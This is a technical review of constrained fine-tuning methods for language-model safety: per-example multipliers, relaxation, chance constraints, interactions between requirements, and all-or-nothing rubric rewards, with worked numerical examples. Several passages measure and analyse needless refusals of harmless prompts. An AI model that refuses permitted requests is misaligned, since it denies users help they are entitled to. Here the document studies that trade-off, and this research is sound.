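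The evidence that rectification caused the improvement is weaker. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone, but the Alpaca-7B baseline is a model Dai and colleagues had released earlier, and the two methods used different learning rates on Llama3.2-3B. RePO reached a lower average cost on both models, so part of its lead may come from stronger pressure towards safety in general. A Safe RLHF run with a lower limit would have helped to separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of rectification. The test prompts were mostly harmful or sensitive, so the results provide little evidence about needless refusals.

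### A multiplier for each example

RePO still has one λ for all responses. Hounie and colleagues instead give each training example its own multiplier.

Consider two prompts, one easy and one hard, for which the ideal policy has a closed form. Without a safety penalty, the model would answer the easy prompt unsafely 50% of the time and the hard one 95% of the time. With β = 1, a penalty weight of λ divides the odds of an unsafe answer by e^λ.

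| Rule | Price on easy prompt | Price on hard prompt | Unsafe answers, easy | Unsafe answers, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| Average of at most 10% | 4.46 | 4.46 | 1.1% | 18.8% |
| At most 10% on each prompt | 2.20 | 5.20 | 10% | 10% |

The single penalty weight is too high for the easy prompt and too low for the hard one. A developer could tighten the average limit until only 10% of answers to the hard prompt were unsafe, but this would raise the weight to 5.20 for both prompts. Unsafe answers to the easy prompt would fall to 0.6%, which is lower than required and reduces helpfulness.

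In their safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues start from a version of Llama-7B that is helpful but unsafe. The objective keeps the new model close to the old one on ordinary instructions, as measured by the KL divergence. There are two kinds of limit:

- On every unsafe prompt, the probability of a standard refusal must be above a threshold.
- On every harmless prompt, the probability of a refusal must be below another threshold.

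The limits apply to the average log-probability per token of the refusal text. On harmless prompts the limit is −2, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the refusal's tokens must be at most 13.5%. This constraint only requires computing the probability of a given text, so it needs no sampling, cost model, or pairs of better and worse responses. But it covers only the refusal text in the training data, so a model could meet the limit on harmless prompts and still decline them in other words.

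The multipliers add almost no computation or memory to training. When an example appears in a batch, the forward pass already computes its constraint violation, which the program uses to update that example's multiplier. Each multiplier is one number, far smaller than the text of the example, and can stay in ordinary memory until the program needs it. On a passage-ranking task, an epoch took about 910 seconds with a limit on every example and 939 with a limit on the average, a difference well within the variation between runs.

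The safety data came from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses labelled by crowdworkers. Hounie and colleagues kept only examples with unanimous agreement among at least three annotators, and sampled 4,200 from each of three categories: violence, financial crime and privacy violations. In the table, the win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which GPT-5.1 preferred the fine-tuned model's response to the starting model's, adjusted for length. A Safe RLHF cost model judged harmlessness on a separate set of prompts.

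| Training | Win rate | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, safest setting | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average limit of −0.32 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit of −0.28 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average limit of −0.24 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Limit on every example | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |

The model with a separate limit on every example had nearly the same safety as the model with the strictest average limit, but lost 5 points of win rate instead of 9. Hounie and colleagues attribute the difference to a much larger KL divergence under the average limit, but their results are inconsistent. The average-limit model's divergence is 5 in one table and 0.17 in another, close to the 0.15 of the model with separate limits. In the first table, its harmlessness rate is 78% with a spread of 30 points,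 against 96% with a spread of 2 for separate limits. Average limits may therefore have produced less consistent models, which would be a practical advantage for separate limits even if the best runs were similar.

The distribution of violations is the more direct test. Hounie and colleagues measured the average loss on the worst 5% of test examples. For safety, it was 0.09 with a limit on every example and 0.31 with a limit on the average. The difference was much larger for ranking, where the model had to score the relevant passage above nine others by a margin while preferring short passages. The worst 5% of violations averaged 1.5 with limits on every example, and between 112 and 145 with five different limits on the average. Raising a fixed penalty a hundredfold reduced the worst-5% average from 224 to 21, but increased the loss on the main objective from 2.4 to 81.

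In the ranking and safety experiments, setting a separate limit for each example gave a better value of the main objective than limiting the average. In theory this should never happen, because any model that meets a limit on every example also meets the same limit on average. If the limits were comparable, training with the average limit did not find the best model that limit allowed. Part of the benefit of separate limits may therefore come from easier optimisation.

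An experiment on software tools shows compensation between types of request. A model with 1 billion parameters had to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information or state that no suitable tool was available. With average limits, it scored 87.1 for recognising that it had no suitable tool but only 60.2 for asking follow-up questions. With a limit on every example, the scores were 79.1 and 77.2. (These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms.)

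### Relaxing limits that cost too much

Some limits may be impossible to meet, for example because an annotator mislabelled a prompt. The multiplier for such an example would rise throughout training and distort the model. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each limit to loosen by an amount u and add a penalty of ρu² to the loss. The developer chooses ρ, and u is learned for each example during training.

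Loosening a limit improves the objective at a rate of λ, the limit's multiplier, and raises the penalty at a rate of 2ρu. The best u makes these rates equal, which gives u = λ/(2ρ), so the examples with the highest multipliers have their limits loosened most. Training doesn't have to store u, because shrinking each multiplier a little at every update has the same effect. If an example exceeds its limit by a fixed amount v that training cannot reduce, its multiplier now levels off at 2ρv instead of growing forever.

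The update rule in the appendix of *Every Sample Counts* divides the shrinking term by ρ one time too many, according to the paper's proof. If the code did the same, setting ρ to 10 in the experiments had the effect of setting it to 100.

Relaxing the limits also guarantees that the problem has a solution, because any model becomes feasible once the limits are loose enough. Hounie and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem's augmented Lagrangian has no duality gap on the training examples, without assuming that a strictly feasible model exists.

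In the safety experiment, relaxing the limits made the model a little more helpful but much less safe. With ρ = 20, the win rate rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, but refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 99.8% to 73.0%. With ρ = 5, the win rate was 49.9% and refusals fell to 21.0%. Relaxed limits were also not clearly better than average limits. The model with an average limit of −0.28 had a win rate 2.6 points lower than the model with ρ = 20, but 88.0% of its responses were harmless, compared with 76.6% for the ρ = 20 model.

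### What a sample can show about every prompt

A developer can check a limit only on the training examples, but users will send other prompts. Hounie and colleagues met this problem with their first safety dataset, from the Safe RLHF project. Separate limits changed how the model treated the training prompts, but the results on new prompts were almost identical to those of other methods, so they switched to BeaverTails.

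In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) ask when limits that must hold on every example can be learned from a sample. They require that, with high probability, the learned model meets the limit on all but a small share of new cases and its objective is close to the true constrained optimum. The standard condition for learning averages, that sample averages come close to true averages for all candidate models at once, is not enough here.

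Their counterexample has a single parameter θ, which should be as close to 1 as possible but must not exceed any x that can occur. The values of x lie between 0 and 1 and come arbitrarily close to 0, so the only safe choice is θ = 0. A learner with N examples sets θ to the smallest x in its sample.

The error in θ depends on how rare small values are. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest of 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001, and θ is nearly right. But if the probability of a value below x is about e^(−1/x) when x is small, the smallest of 1,000 examples is about 0.14 and the smallest of a million is about 0.07, so a thousand times more data only halves the error. If small values are even rarer, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

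In both cases the learner violates the limit on only about one new example in N. The error is in the objective value, which looks better than any choice that meets the limit on every example could achieve, because the sample left out the cases where meeting the limit makes the objective much worse. For a language model, these would be rare prompts that are very hard to handle safely without making the model less helpful on other prompts.

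The multipliers show when this happens. Boero and colleagues prove that the optimal multiplier for a case equals its importance divided by its probability. Importance is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit for that case were loosened. If a type of prompt makes up 1% of the data and has a total importance of 0.5, its multiplier is 50. In the counterexample, all the importance falls on x = 0, which has probability zero, so the multiplier is infinite.

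If no optimal multiplier exceeds a number γ, the dual value computed from the sample differs from the true one by at most

2ζ₀ + γζ

with high probability. Here ζ₀ and ζ are the largest errors in estimating the average objective and the average constraint loss from a sample. The proof works because a Lagrangian with bounded multipliers is just a weighted average, and samples estimate such averages reliably when no single case can have an enormous weight. These errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so a tenfold increase in γ requires about 100 times as many examples to keep the second term the same.

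For a network, the duality gap adds a further error. Boero and colleagues prove a bound that, like those described earlier, grows with the parametrisation gap and the multipliers.

### Why clipping works as relaxation

Nothing guarantees that the optimal multipliers are small, but a developer can enforce a bound by clipping every multiplier at γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this is the same as loosening the limits at a price of γ per unit. For a single example with violation v, the argument takes two lines:

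- If λ can be anything from 0 to γ, the largest value of λv is γ·max(0, v).
- If the limit can be loosened by u at a price of γu, the cheapest sufficient choice is u = max(0, v), which also costs γ·max(0, v).

RePO's penalty has the same form, with λ in place of γ. Once λ reaches its cap, RePO effectively becomes a relaxed method too, although it applies the penalty to the model's own responses instead of fixed training examples.

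A linear penalty produces sparse relaxation, because it loosens the constraint only on examples whose multiplier would otherwise exceed γ. In the two-prompt example, clipping the multipliers at γ = 4 leaves the easy prompt at 10%, because its multiplier is only 2.20, and lets the hard one rise to 26.9%. A quadratic penalty with ρ = 12 loosens the hard prompt by almost the same amount, to 26.7%, but also lets the easy one rise to 16.7%. Clipping therefore seems the better choice when a developer expects a few impossible examples among many reasonable ones. A quadratic penalty discourages very large violations more strongly, because each further unit of violation adds a larger penalty than the last.

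Boero and colleagues trained a small classifier, rather than a language model, to predict whether a group of cooperating AI agents will solve a programming task. Most of the tasks came from the MBPP benchmark, and far fewer came from HumanEval. As the theory predicts, the HumanEval examples ended up with larger multipliers. Clipping at γ = 1 reduced the loss on HumanEval by 11.2% compared with ordinary training and improved accuracy by 10.0%. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, because most of the extra loss was on examples that the classifier still got right with less confidence.

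### Limiting how many examples fail

A chance constraint caps the share of violations, for example P(c > b) ≤ 5%. It is weaker than a limit on every example, but very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a chance constraint in fine-tuning to cap the share of examples on which the new model does worse than the old one. They test the method on poisoned fine-tuning data.

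Training can't use the violation count directly because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smooth upper bound. If v is the amount by which an example exceeds its limit, one possible bound is 2σ(v/τ), where σ is the logistic function and τ > 0 sets how sharply the bound rises. This bound is at least 1 for every violation and positive for every other example, so its average is never below the share of violations.

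Such a bound overestimates the share of examples that violate the limit. Suppose 3 of 100 examples exceed the limit by 1 and the other 97 are below it by 2. With τ = 0.5, the bound is 8.8%, compared with a true share of 3%. With τ = 0.25, the bound falls to 6.0%, but the curve is then almost flat for examples far over the limit. Training would concentrate on borderline examples and neglect the worst ones, because fixing a borderline example is easier and reduces the count just as much. Hounie and colleagues object to chance constraints for a related reason, which is that they permit violations of any size as long as they are rare.

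Entesari and Fazlyab also correct the gradient step so that it respects the cap. Let g be the ordinary step, which improves the main objective, a the gradient of the bound, and s the remaining slack, which is negative when the bound is over the cap. The simplest correction of this kind makes the smallest change to g that keeps g·a at or below s. If g·a is greater than s, it subtracts ((g·a − s)/‖a‖²)·a from g.

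Suppose g is (3, 0) and a is (1, −1). With a slack of 3, the step needs no correction. With no slack, it becomes (1.5, 1.5), which leaves the bound unchanged to first order. If the bound is over the cap by 1, the step becomes (1, 2), which reduces the bound. Unlike PCGrad, this correction does not change the step while there is enough slack, and it still moves the model back towards the cap when the two aims are directly opposed. The factor in front of a acts as a multiplier that depends only on the current step.

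A single cap limits how often costs exceed one threshold. *RAD* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. One such constraint is stochastic dominance, which requires that, for every threshold, the new model's costs exceed it no more often than the reference model's costs do. To check this on two samples of equal size, a developer can sort both lists of costs and confirm that the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any rank.

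Suppose the reference model's costs are −4, −1, 2 and 6, and the new model's are −10, −10, −1 and 7. The new model has a much lower average cost and fewer unsafe responses, but it fails the test because its worst response has a cost of 7, compared with 6 for the reference model. Even this constraint can let the new model become less safe on one prompt if it becomes safer on another, because sorting the costs discards which prompt each one came from.

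### Examples share one network

In distribution space, limits on separate prompts can all be met together if each can be met alone. But in a network, the same weights determine the response to every prompt, so raising one example's multiplier changes the model's behaviour on the others. The higher MBPP loss in the classifier experiment is an example.

The one-weight model from the discussion of duality gaps cannot keep dangerous help at or below 5% while answering at least half of harmless requests. An unrestricted policy could easily meet both limits, since they concern different prompts. When the one-weight model is trained under both limits, their multipliers rise together for as long as training continues. Even a larger network may have this problem when a dangerous request and a harmless one have similar wording.

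Shared weights are also why training on examples works. If the model could adjust its response to each training prompt independently, meeting the limits on those prompts would have no effect on new ones. The model may have failed on the first safety dataset because it had enough freedom to fit the training examples individually, so what it learned did not carry over to new prompts.

### Are limits on every example too brittle?

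Pandit and colleagues object that enforcing a limit on every example is brittle. Errors in the scores are a good reason for this concern. Suppose every response has a true cost of −1 and the cost model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 responses, the errors nearly cancel, so the average is accurate to about 0.01. But about 16% of the responses appear to exceed a limit of 0, though none do. A method with a limit on every response would try to correct all of these, and RePO's λ would rise to its cap because the measured violation never reaches zero.

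Relaxing the constraints stops a few false alarms from dominating training. Clipping caps the weight of any one example, and a quadratic penalty keeps each multiplier proportional to the violation. But relaxation does not help much when the scorer is wrong in the same direction on many examples, because the capped multipliers can still add up to a large total.

Relaxation may also loosen the requirement on the wrong examples. A mislabelled harmless prompt and a dangerous request that the model handles badly can both have large multipliers, and the optimisation treats them alike. The experiments do not settle how serious this is. Hounie and colleagues removed most disputed labels before training, so their data had few outliers that warranted relaxation, and relaxation mainly made the model less safe.

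A developer can reduce the risk by setting a much higher clipping level for the most serious categories, such as help with weapons, than for mild ones. After training, a person can also read the examples whose multipliers reached the clipping level, correct any wrong labels and decide whether the model's behaviour on the correctly labelled ones is acceptable.

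## How requirements interact on the same response

Methods that set a separate multiplier for each example still treat each requirement on its own. But when several requirements apply to the same response, the multiplier on one changes how often the model breaks the others. The earlier example with responses A, B and C (rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1) shows this. Limiting A to a probability of 0.1 took a multiplier of 2.884.

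Suppose the developer also wants B to have a probability of at most 0.3. Before A was restricted, B had a probability of 0.245, so this requirement would have seemed safe to ignore. But the limit on A moves probability to the other two responses and raises B to 0.658, more than twice its limit.

Meeting both limits leaves a probability of 0.6 for C. Since C has a weight of 1, A's weight exp(2 − λ_A) must be 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 and B's weight exp(1 − λ_B) must be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Solving for λ_A and λ_B gives the last row of the table.

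| Limits | A | B | C | λ_A | λ_B | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 1.309 |
| A at most 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.658 | 0.242 | 2.884 | 0 | 0.608 |
| A at most 0.1, B at most 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 3.792 | 1.693 | 0.299 |

The multiplier on A's limit rises from 2.884 to 3.792, although the limit is the same. When only A was limited, most of the probability taken from A went to B, which has a reward of 1. With B also at its limit, all of it has to go to C, which has a reward of 0, so restricting A reduces the expected reward more.

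A developer who sets the multipliers one at a time has to keep readjusting them. With λ_A fixed at 2.884, setting λ_B to 1.50 brings B down to 0.3 but raises A to 0.205. Raising λ_A to 3.72 corrects this but puts B slightly over its limit again. The multipliers settle after a few rounds, each of which may need another training run.

### The covariance rule

The closed-form policy shows how strongly any two requirements interact. Write E_x for an average over the policy's responses to one prompt x.

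1. The slope of the dual function g in λᵢ is bᵢ − E[cᵢ], so how it changes with another price λⱼ depends on how E[cᵢ] changes with λⱼ.
2. The log-probability of a response is log π_ref + s/β − log Z, where s is the net reward. Its derivative with respect to λⱼ is (E_x[cⱼ] − cⱼ(x, y))/β. A higher price on requirement j therefore makes a response less likely if its cost is above the average for that prompt, and more likely if its cost is below.
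3. The average of cᵢ on that prompt changes at the rate E_x[cᵢ·(E_x[cⱼ] − cⱼ)]/β. This equals −Cov_x(cᵢ, cⱼ)/β, where Cov_x is the covariance between the two costs across responses to x.
4. Averaging over prompts gives the second derivative of the dual function:

∂²g/∂λᵢ∂λⱼ = E[Cov_x(cᵢ, cⱼ)]/β.

Huang and colleagues prove this formula for their one-shot method, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states it for several constraints learned from preferences. Under the formula, raising price j by a small amount δ changes the average of cost i by about −δ/β times the covariance.

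In the example where only A is limited, no response is both A and B, so the covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.658 = −0.066. Raising λ_A by 0.1 lowers the probability of A by about 0.009 and raises the probability of B by about 0.007. With β = 0.1 and the same response probabilities, both effects would be ten times as large.

The covariance between violations of two rules has to be computed over responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are risky. On each risky prompt, the model breaks each rule 50% of the time and both together 20% of the time. On the other prompts it breaks neither. The covariance is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 within a risky prompt and −0.025 on average over all prompts, so a higher penalty for breaking one rule would make the model break the other more often. Pooling all the responses gives a covariance of +0.0375, which would wrongly suggest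 that the higher penalty reduces violations of both. The pooled figure is positive only because both kinds of violation occur on the same prompts.

A developer can estimate these covariances before training, from the same stored scores and weights that the one-shot method uses to compute the prices.

### Substitutes, duplicates and separate requirements

Two requirements are substitutes if their covariance is negative, as with A and B. Economists call butter and margarine substitutes because a higher price for one increases demand for the other. If a user wants to pressure a former partner, the company's assistant might give the partner's address, draft a threatening message or refuse. Penalising only the address makes the threatening message and the refusal more likely by the same proportion. When the limits on two substitutes are both active, tightening either one raises both multipliers.

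A positive covariance reverses the effects. If most responses that reveal the address also contain the threat, raising the multiplier on privacy violations also reduces harassment, and the multiplier needed for harassment falls, perhaps to zero. A requirement may therefore have a multiplier of zero only because another requirement's multiplier is already enough to satisfy it.

Duplicate requirements are the extreme case. Suppose the developer has two scorers that both measure the probability of A, each with a limit of 0.1. The policy depends only on the sum of their multipliers, so multipliers of 2.884 and 0 give the same model as 1 and 1.884. Because many pairs of multipliers give the same unique best policy, it would be a mistake to use the individual values to rank the requirements by how much they reduce helpfulness. Duplicates also make overshooting more likely in ordinary Lagrangian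 training. Both multipliers rise with the same violation, so their total moves twice as fast, as if the developer had doubled the step size.

Near-duplicate requirements slow convergence. If the scores for two requirements have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, the dual function curves 199 times as much when both multipliers rise together as when one rises and the other falls. A step size small enough for the steep direction makes very slow progress in the flat one. Huang and colleagues' bound on the number of steps grows as the smallest curvature shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound on the distance between the best multipliers for a network and those for an ideal policy. Their bound grows with one over the square root of that curvature.

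When two requirements are near-duplicates, it is hard to determine how to split the weight between their multipliers, but the split hardly changes the policy. Moving 0.5 from one multiplier to the other leaves the model almost the same. The split matters mainly if the developer cares about the few responses on which the two scorers disagree.

Redundancy can also involve more than two requirements. Suppose every response is exactly one of three types, A, B or C, and the developer limits the share of each. Give each type an indicator that is 1 for responses of that type and 0 for the rest. No two indicators are duplicates, and every pair has a negative covariance, but the three always add up to 1, so adding the same amount to all three Lagrange multipliers leaves the policy unchanged. If the limits are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, no policy can meet them all because they add up to only 0.9, although each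 could be met alone. The total of the three multipliers then rises by 0.1 times the step size at every update, without end.

Huang and colleagues rule out redundancy by assuming that no weighted combination of the costs depends on the prompt alone. Zhang and colleagues make the stricter assumption that, on every prompt, the responses' score vectors span all m dimensions and some response scores zero on everything. (Without the zero response, a single score that is always 1 would span its one dimension without ever varying.) They consider this easy to satisfy because there are so many possible responses. But a cost for needless refusals is zero for every response to a dangerous request, so the assumption fails on such prompts. Huang and colleagues' weaker condition is still enough to make the dual function's minimum unique, because that function contains only the covariances averaged over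 prompts.

Requirements with zero covariance on every prompt can be tuned separately. Limits on dangerous help and on needless refusals are an example, because at most one of the two costs can vary on any one prompt. Two yes/no costs can also be tuned separately if they are independent on each prompt before the developer sets any multipliers. They then stay independent whatever the multipliers, because the exponential in the closed form splits into one factor for each cost. These results hold when optimising directly over response distributions, but not necessarily when training a network with shared weights.

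### Meeting every requirement at once

Correctly set Lagrange multipliers keep each average within its limit, but they do not control how often a response meets all the requirements. Suppose an assistant has twenty requirements and breaks each on 1% of its responses. The share of responses that break at least one requirement is 1% if the violations all fall on the same responses, 20% if no two coincide, and 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%, if they are independent. Boero and colleagues point out that different regions of the data may violate different requirements, so every constraint holds on average while no region satisfies them all.

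Engineers who work with chance constraints have two standard ways to control the joint rate. One is to divide the allowed rate among the constraints. To keep the share of responses with any violation to at most 1%, a developer can limit each of the twenty rates to 0.05%, because the joint rate cannot exceed their sum. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that this can be very conservative when the constraints are correlated. If every rate were at its limit and all the violations coincided, the joint rate would be 0.05%, twenty times stricter than the developer wanted. If the violations were independent, it would be 0.995%, almost the full 1% allowed.

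The other way is to put a single limit on the largest violation. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that this is equivalent to the joint constraint, whereas dividing up the joint constraint gives only a conservative approximation.

Weighted sums cannot make up for the missing information. Suppose two models are equally helpful and equally far from the reference model, and they respond to a set of difficult requests as follows.

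| Model | Breaks both rules | Breaks only privacy | Breaks only harassment | Breaks neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Q | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Two models, P and Q, can each break two rules equally often and still differ in how many of their responses are acceptable. Suppose each model breaks each rule in half its responses. P breaks both rules in the same responses, so the other half are acceptable, while Q breaks exactly one rule in every response, so none are. A weighted sum of penalties doesn't distinguish the models, because both have a total penalty of 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ for any weights w₁ and w₂. Limits on how often each rule is broken on average don't distinguish them either, because any pair of limits allows both models or neither.

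We can fix this by limiting a new cost that is 1 if the response breaks any rule and 0 otherwise. Its average is 50% for P and 100% for Q. This cost is not a weighted sum of the others, but it still scores each response individually, so its average is linear in the policy. The proof of zero duality gap in distribution space therefore applies unchanged, as long as the problem with the new limit is strictly feasible. The closed-form policy needs only one multiplier for the new limit.

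A joint limit does not replace the separate ones, because it treats all violations alike. In the three-response example, limiting "A or B" to 0.4 allows the same total as the two separate limits. The best policy then applies the same penalty of 2.719 to both responses and gives A a probability of 0.292 and B 0.108. A developer who had limited A to 0.1 because it was more harmful would get it nearly three times as often. A joint limit also removes the incentive to limit the damage, because once a response has revealed the address, adding a threat brings no further penalty. A company would do well to keep separate limits on its most serious requirements alongside the joint one.

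P is not always preferable to Q, either. An address and a threat may do much more harm in one message than in two messages to different people. The developer can then add a cost for breaking both rules in one response, which averages 50% for P and zero for Q.

### When the joint signal is sparse

The drawback researchers mention most often is sparsity. Suppose the model meets each of twenty requirements 70% of the time, independently. Only 0.08% of its responses then meet all twenty, and about 99% of groups of 16 responses contain no such response, so GRPO has no success to compare with the failures. At 90% per requirement, 12% of responses meet all twenty, and only 13% of groups contain no success.

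The incentive to improve a single requirement changes in the same way. If the requirements are independent and pᵢ is the chance of meeting requirement i, the chance of meeting them all is p₁p₂…pₙ. The slope of this product with respect to pᵢ is the product of the other probabilities, while the slope of the average share met is always 1/n. For twenty requirements, the average has a slope of 0.05. The product has a slope of 0.001 when every probability is 70% and 0.83 when every probability is 99%. The two slopes are equal when every probability is about 85%.

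The product also gives more weight to whichever requirement the model meets least often. If the model meets one requirement 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, the product's slope is 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. A plain average weights both equally, so the model can raise it by improving on whichever is easier.

For safety limits that a model rarely breaks, by contrast, a joint cost gives a signal in many more groups than any separate cost does. If each of twenty independent rules has a violation rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a violation of a given rule, but 96% contain a violation of at least one rule. However, the joint cost does not show which rule a response broke.

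If the costs are graded, the developer can replace the yes/no score with the largest amount by which any cost exceeds its threshold. Any reduction in that amount then improves the score, even if the response remains unacceptable.

### Averages of outcomes, or outcomes on average

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has general terms for the difference between P and Q. Researchers in the field express preferences among outcomes as a utility function, which turns several scores into one number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes two ways to apply it. Scalarised expected return averages each score, then applies the utility function to the averages. Expected scalarised return applies the utility function to each outcome, then averages the results.

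The survey gives an example with two policies. The first earns an average of 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and the second earns 1 on each, so the first is better if the averages matter. But the first policy has a utility of zero in every episode, which happens when each episode earns reward on only one objective and the utility requires both. If individual episodes matter, the second policy is better.

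The two criteria agree whenever the utility is a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) restates this and notes that the criteria can favour different policies when the utility is non-linear. A rule such as "a response is acceptable only if it breaks no requirement" is non-linear, so no choice of weights separates P from Q.

The appropriate criterion depends on who bears the outcome. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment with side effects, where each patient cares about their own result, not the average over patients. A commuter choosing how to travel can reasonably go by the average and accept an occasional delay. A company's quota for needless refusals is like the commute, but the requirement that a single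 reply both protect a person's privacy and avoid harassing them is closer to the medical case.

The criterion based on individual outcomes is also mathematically convenient for language models, because the average utility is linear in the policy, however complicated the utility is. Conditions on averages, by contrast, can make the set of acceptable policies non-convex. Suppose the company accepts any model that keeps at least one of two violation rates below 10%. A model with rates of 40% and 0% passes, and so does one with 0% and 40%, but an equal mixture of the two has rates of 20% on both and fails.

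The developer also has to decide what counts as one outcome. *It's a matter of timescale* describes another option, which is to apply the utility to each step's reward and add up the results. For an assistant, a step might be one message and the whole outcome a conversation. A model that gives a street in one message and the house number in the next might pass a check on each message and still disclose the address.

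### All-or-nothing rewards in practice

Most experiments on meeting several requirements in the same response use detailed instructions rather than safety requirements. For each prompt, a rubric lists criteria for a good response, and a language model checks them one by one. Training can reward the share of criteria met or reward only responses that meet them all.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by human experts. The rubrics average between 6 and 10 criteria, depending on the type of task. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training, met 79.2% of the benchmark's criteria but met all of them on only 44.3% of prompts. If failures had been independent and equally likely on every criterion, the second figure would have been about 18%, so the failures are concentrated in fewer responses. This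 is probably partly because some prompts are harder than others, so the gap does not show that the criteria interact within a response.

*SWE-IF* (2025) found that when programming tasks came with three or more instructions, most advanced models of the time followed all of them in less than half of cases. It describes the decline as instructions are added as multiplicative. If a model follows each of three instructions independently and less than 79% of the time, it will follow all three less than half the time.

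He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with three reward designs. The hybrid reward is the average of an all-or-nothing score and the share of criteria met. The table shows the percentage of responses that meet every criterion.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
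| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

He and colleagues conclude that stricter rewards work better. The all-or-nothing reward has the highest average, but the other results are less clear. Rewarding the share of criteria met gives the best score on instructions from earlier turns, by 8 points, but leaves the model 11 points worse on complex instructions than before training. The hybrid's three scores average 52.8, not the 55.7 in the paper, so that row contains a misprint. If the misprint is in the average, the hybrid scores lowest of the three designs. The paper also gives no measure of variation between runs.

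One proposed explanation for the all-or-nothing reward's advantage over rewarding the share of criteria met is that it matches the test, which is surely part of the reason. Another is that errors in checking individual criteria add noise to the share. This is less convincing, since both rewards depend on the same checks. If the checker wrongly fails each of eight criteria 5% of the time, independently, a perfect response loses its entire all-or-nothing reward 34% of the time.

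*Rubrics to Tokens* compares the all-or-nothing reward with the reward for the share of criteria met, using three smaller models and four benchmarks. All-or-nothing training did better on the benchmark's main measure in 9 of 12 cases. Three of the benchmarks also report the average share of criteria met, and all-or-nothing training was ahead in 6 of those 9 comparisons, even though the other reward targets this share directly. The target alone therefore can't explain the difference, and training must have gone better in some other way. With Llama3.2-3B, training on the share of criteria met became unstable, and accuracy on training prompts fell sharply. The largest gaps were with this model, including 66.8% against 56.9% on one benchmark.

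The paper attributes the problem to ambiguity in the reward. Two responses that meet different halves of a rubric get the same score, which doesn't show which parts of each response were good. The paper's method trains a second network to predict which tokens are relevant to each criterion. If a response contains a forbidden word, for example, the penalty falls mainly on that word. With an all-or-nothing reward, the token scores also provide a signal when every response in a group fails. Adding them improved the all-or-nothing results in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, and increased computation by 8.5%.

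*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) deals with sparsity by changing the prompt. If a response meets only some of the instructions, the method deletes the unmet ones from the prompt and counts the response as a success for the shorter version. This works when the requirements are part of the prompt. It doesn't work for a rule that applies to every prompt, such as a company's rule against revealing addresses, because editing the prompt doesn't remove the rule.

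The case for rewarding the share of criteria met is strongest when rubrics are long. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses this reward for tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each, because it gives credit for partial success. A model that met each of 25 independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all of them in about 7% of its responses.

### Gates between requirements

Several methods combine the two rewards by making only some requirements strict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, but it drops to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. Good results on the other criteria therefore cannot make up for an essential failure.

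*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a fixed reward for each criterion lets a model earn reward for meeting easy criteria while missing the one that matters. Its method groups related criteria and awards a group's weight only when the response meets every criterion in the group. If a model met each of twenty independent criteria 70% of the time, it would meet all four criteria in a given group on 24% of its responses, but all twenty on only 0.08%. Grouping keeps most of the strictness where it is needed, as long as the criteria that must be met together are in the same group.

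A gate counts one reward only when another reaches a threshold t. Liu and colleagues tested a simple gate with GDPO, in which an answer earned its reward for brevity only if it was correct.

For the company's assistant, a gate could multiply the helpfulness score by zero whenever a response breaks a safety rule. A Lagrangian penalty with a multiplier of 2 subtracts 2 points for every violation, whereas the gate subtracts the response's whole helpfulness score, which might be 5 points or half a point. The gate's penalty isn't tied to a target violation rate, so a developer who needs the rate below 1% still has to measure it and may need a multiplier as well.

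A gate also requires non-negative scores. Reward models trained on comparisons often give negative scores, and a response with a helpfulness score of −2 would gain two points by breaking a rule. Shifting all the scores up until the lowest is zero prevents this, but it also increases the penalty for every violation by the size of the shift.

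## What changes as the number of requirements grows

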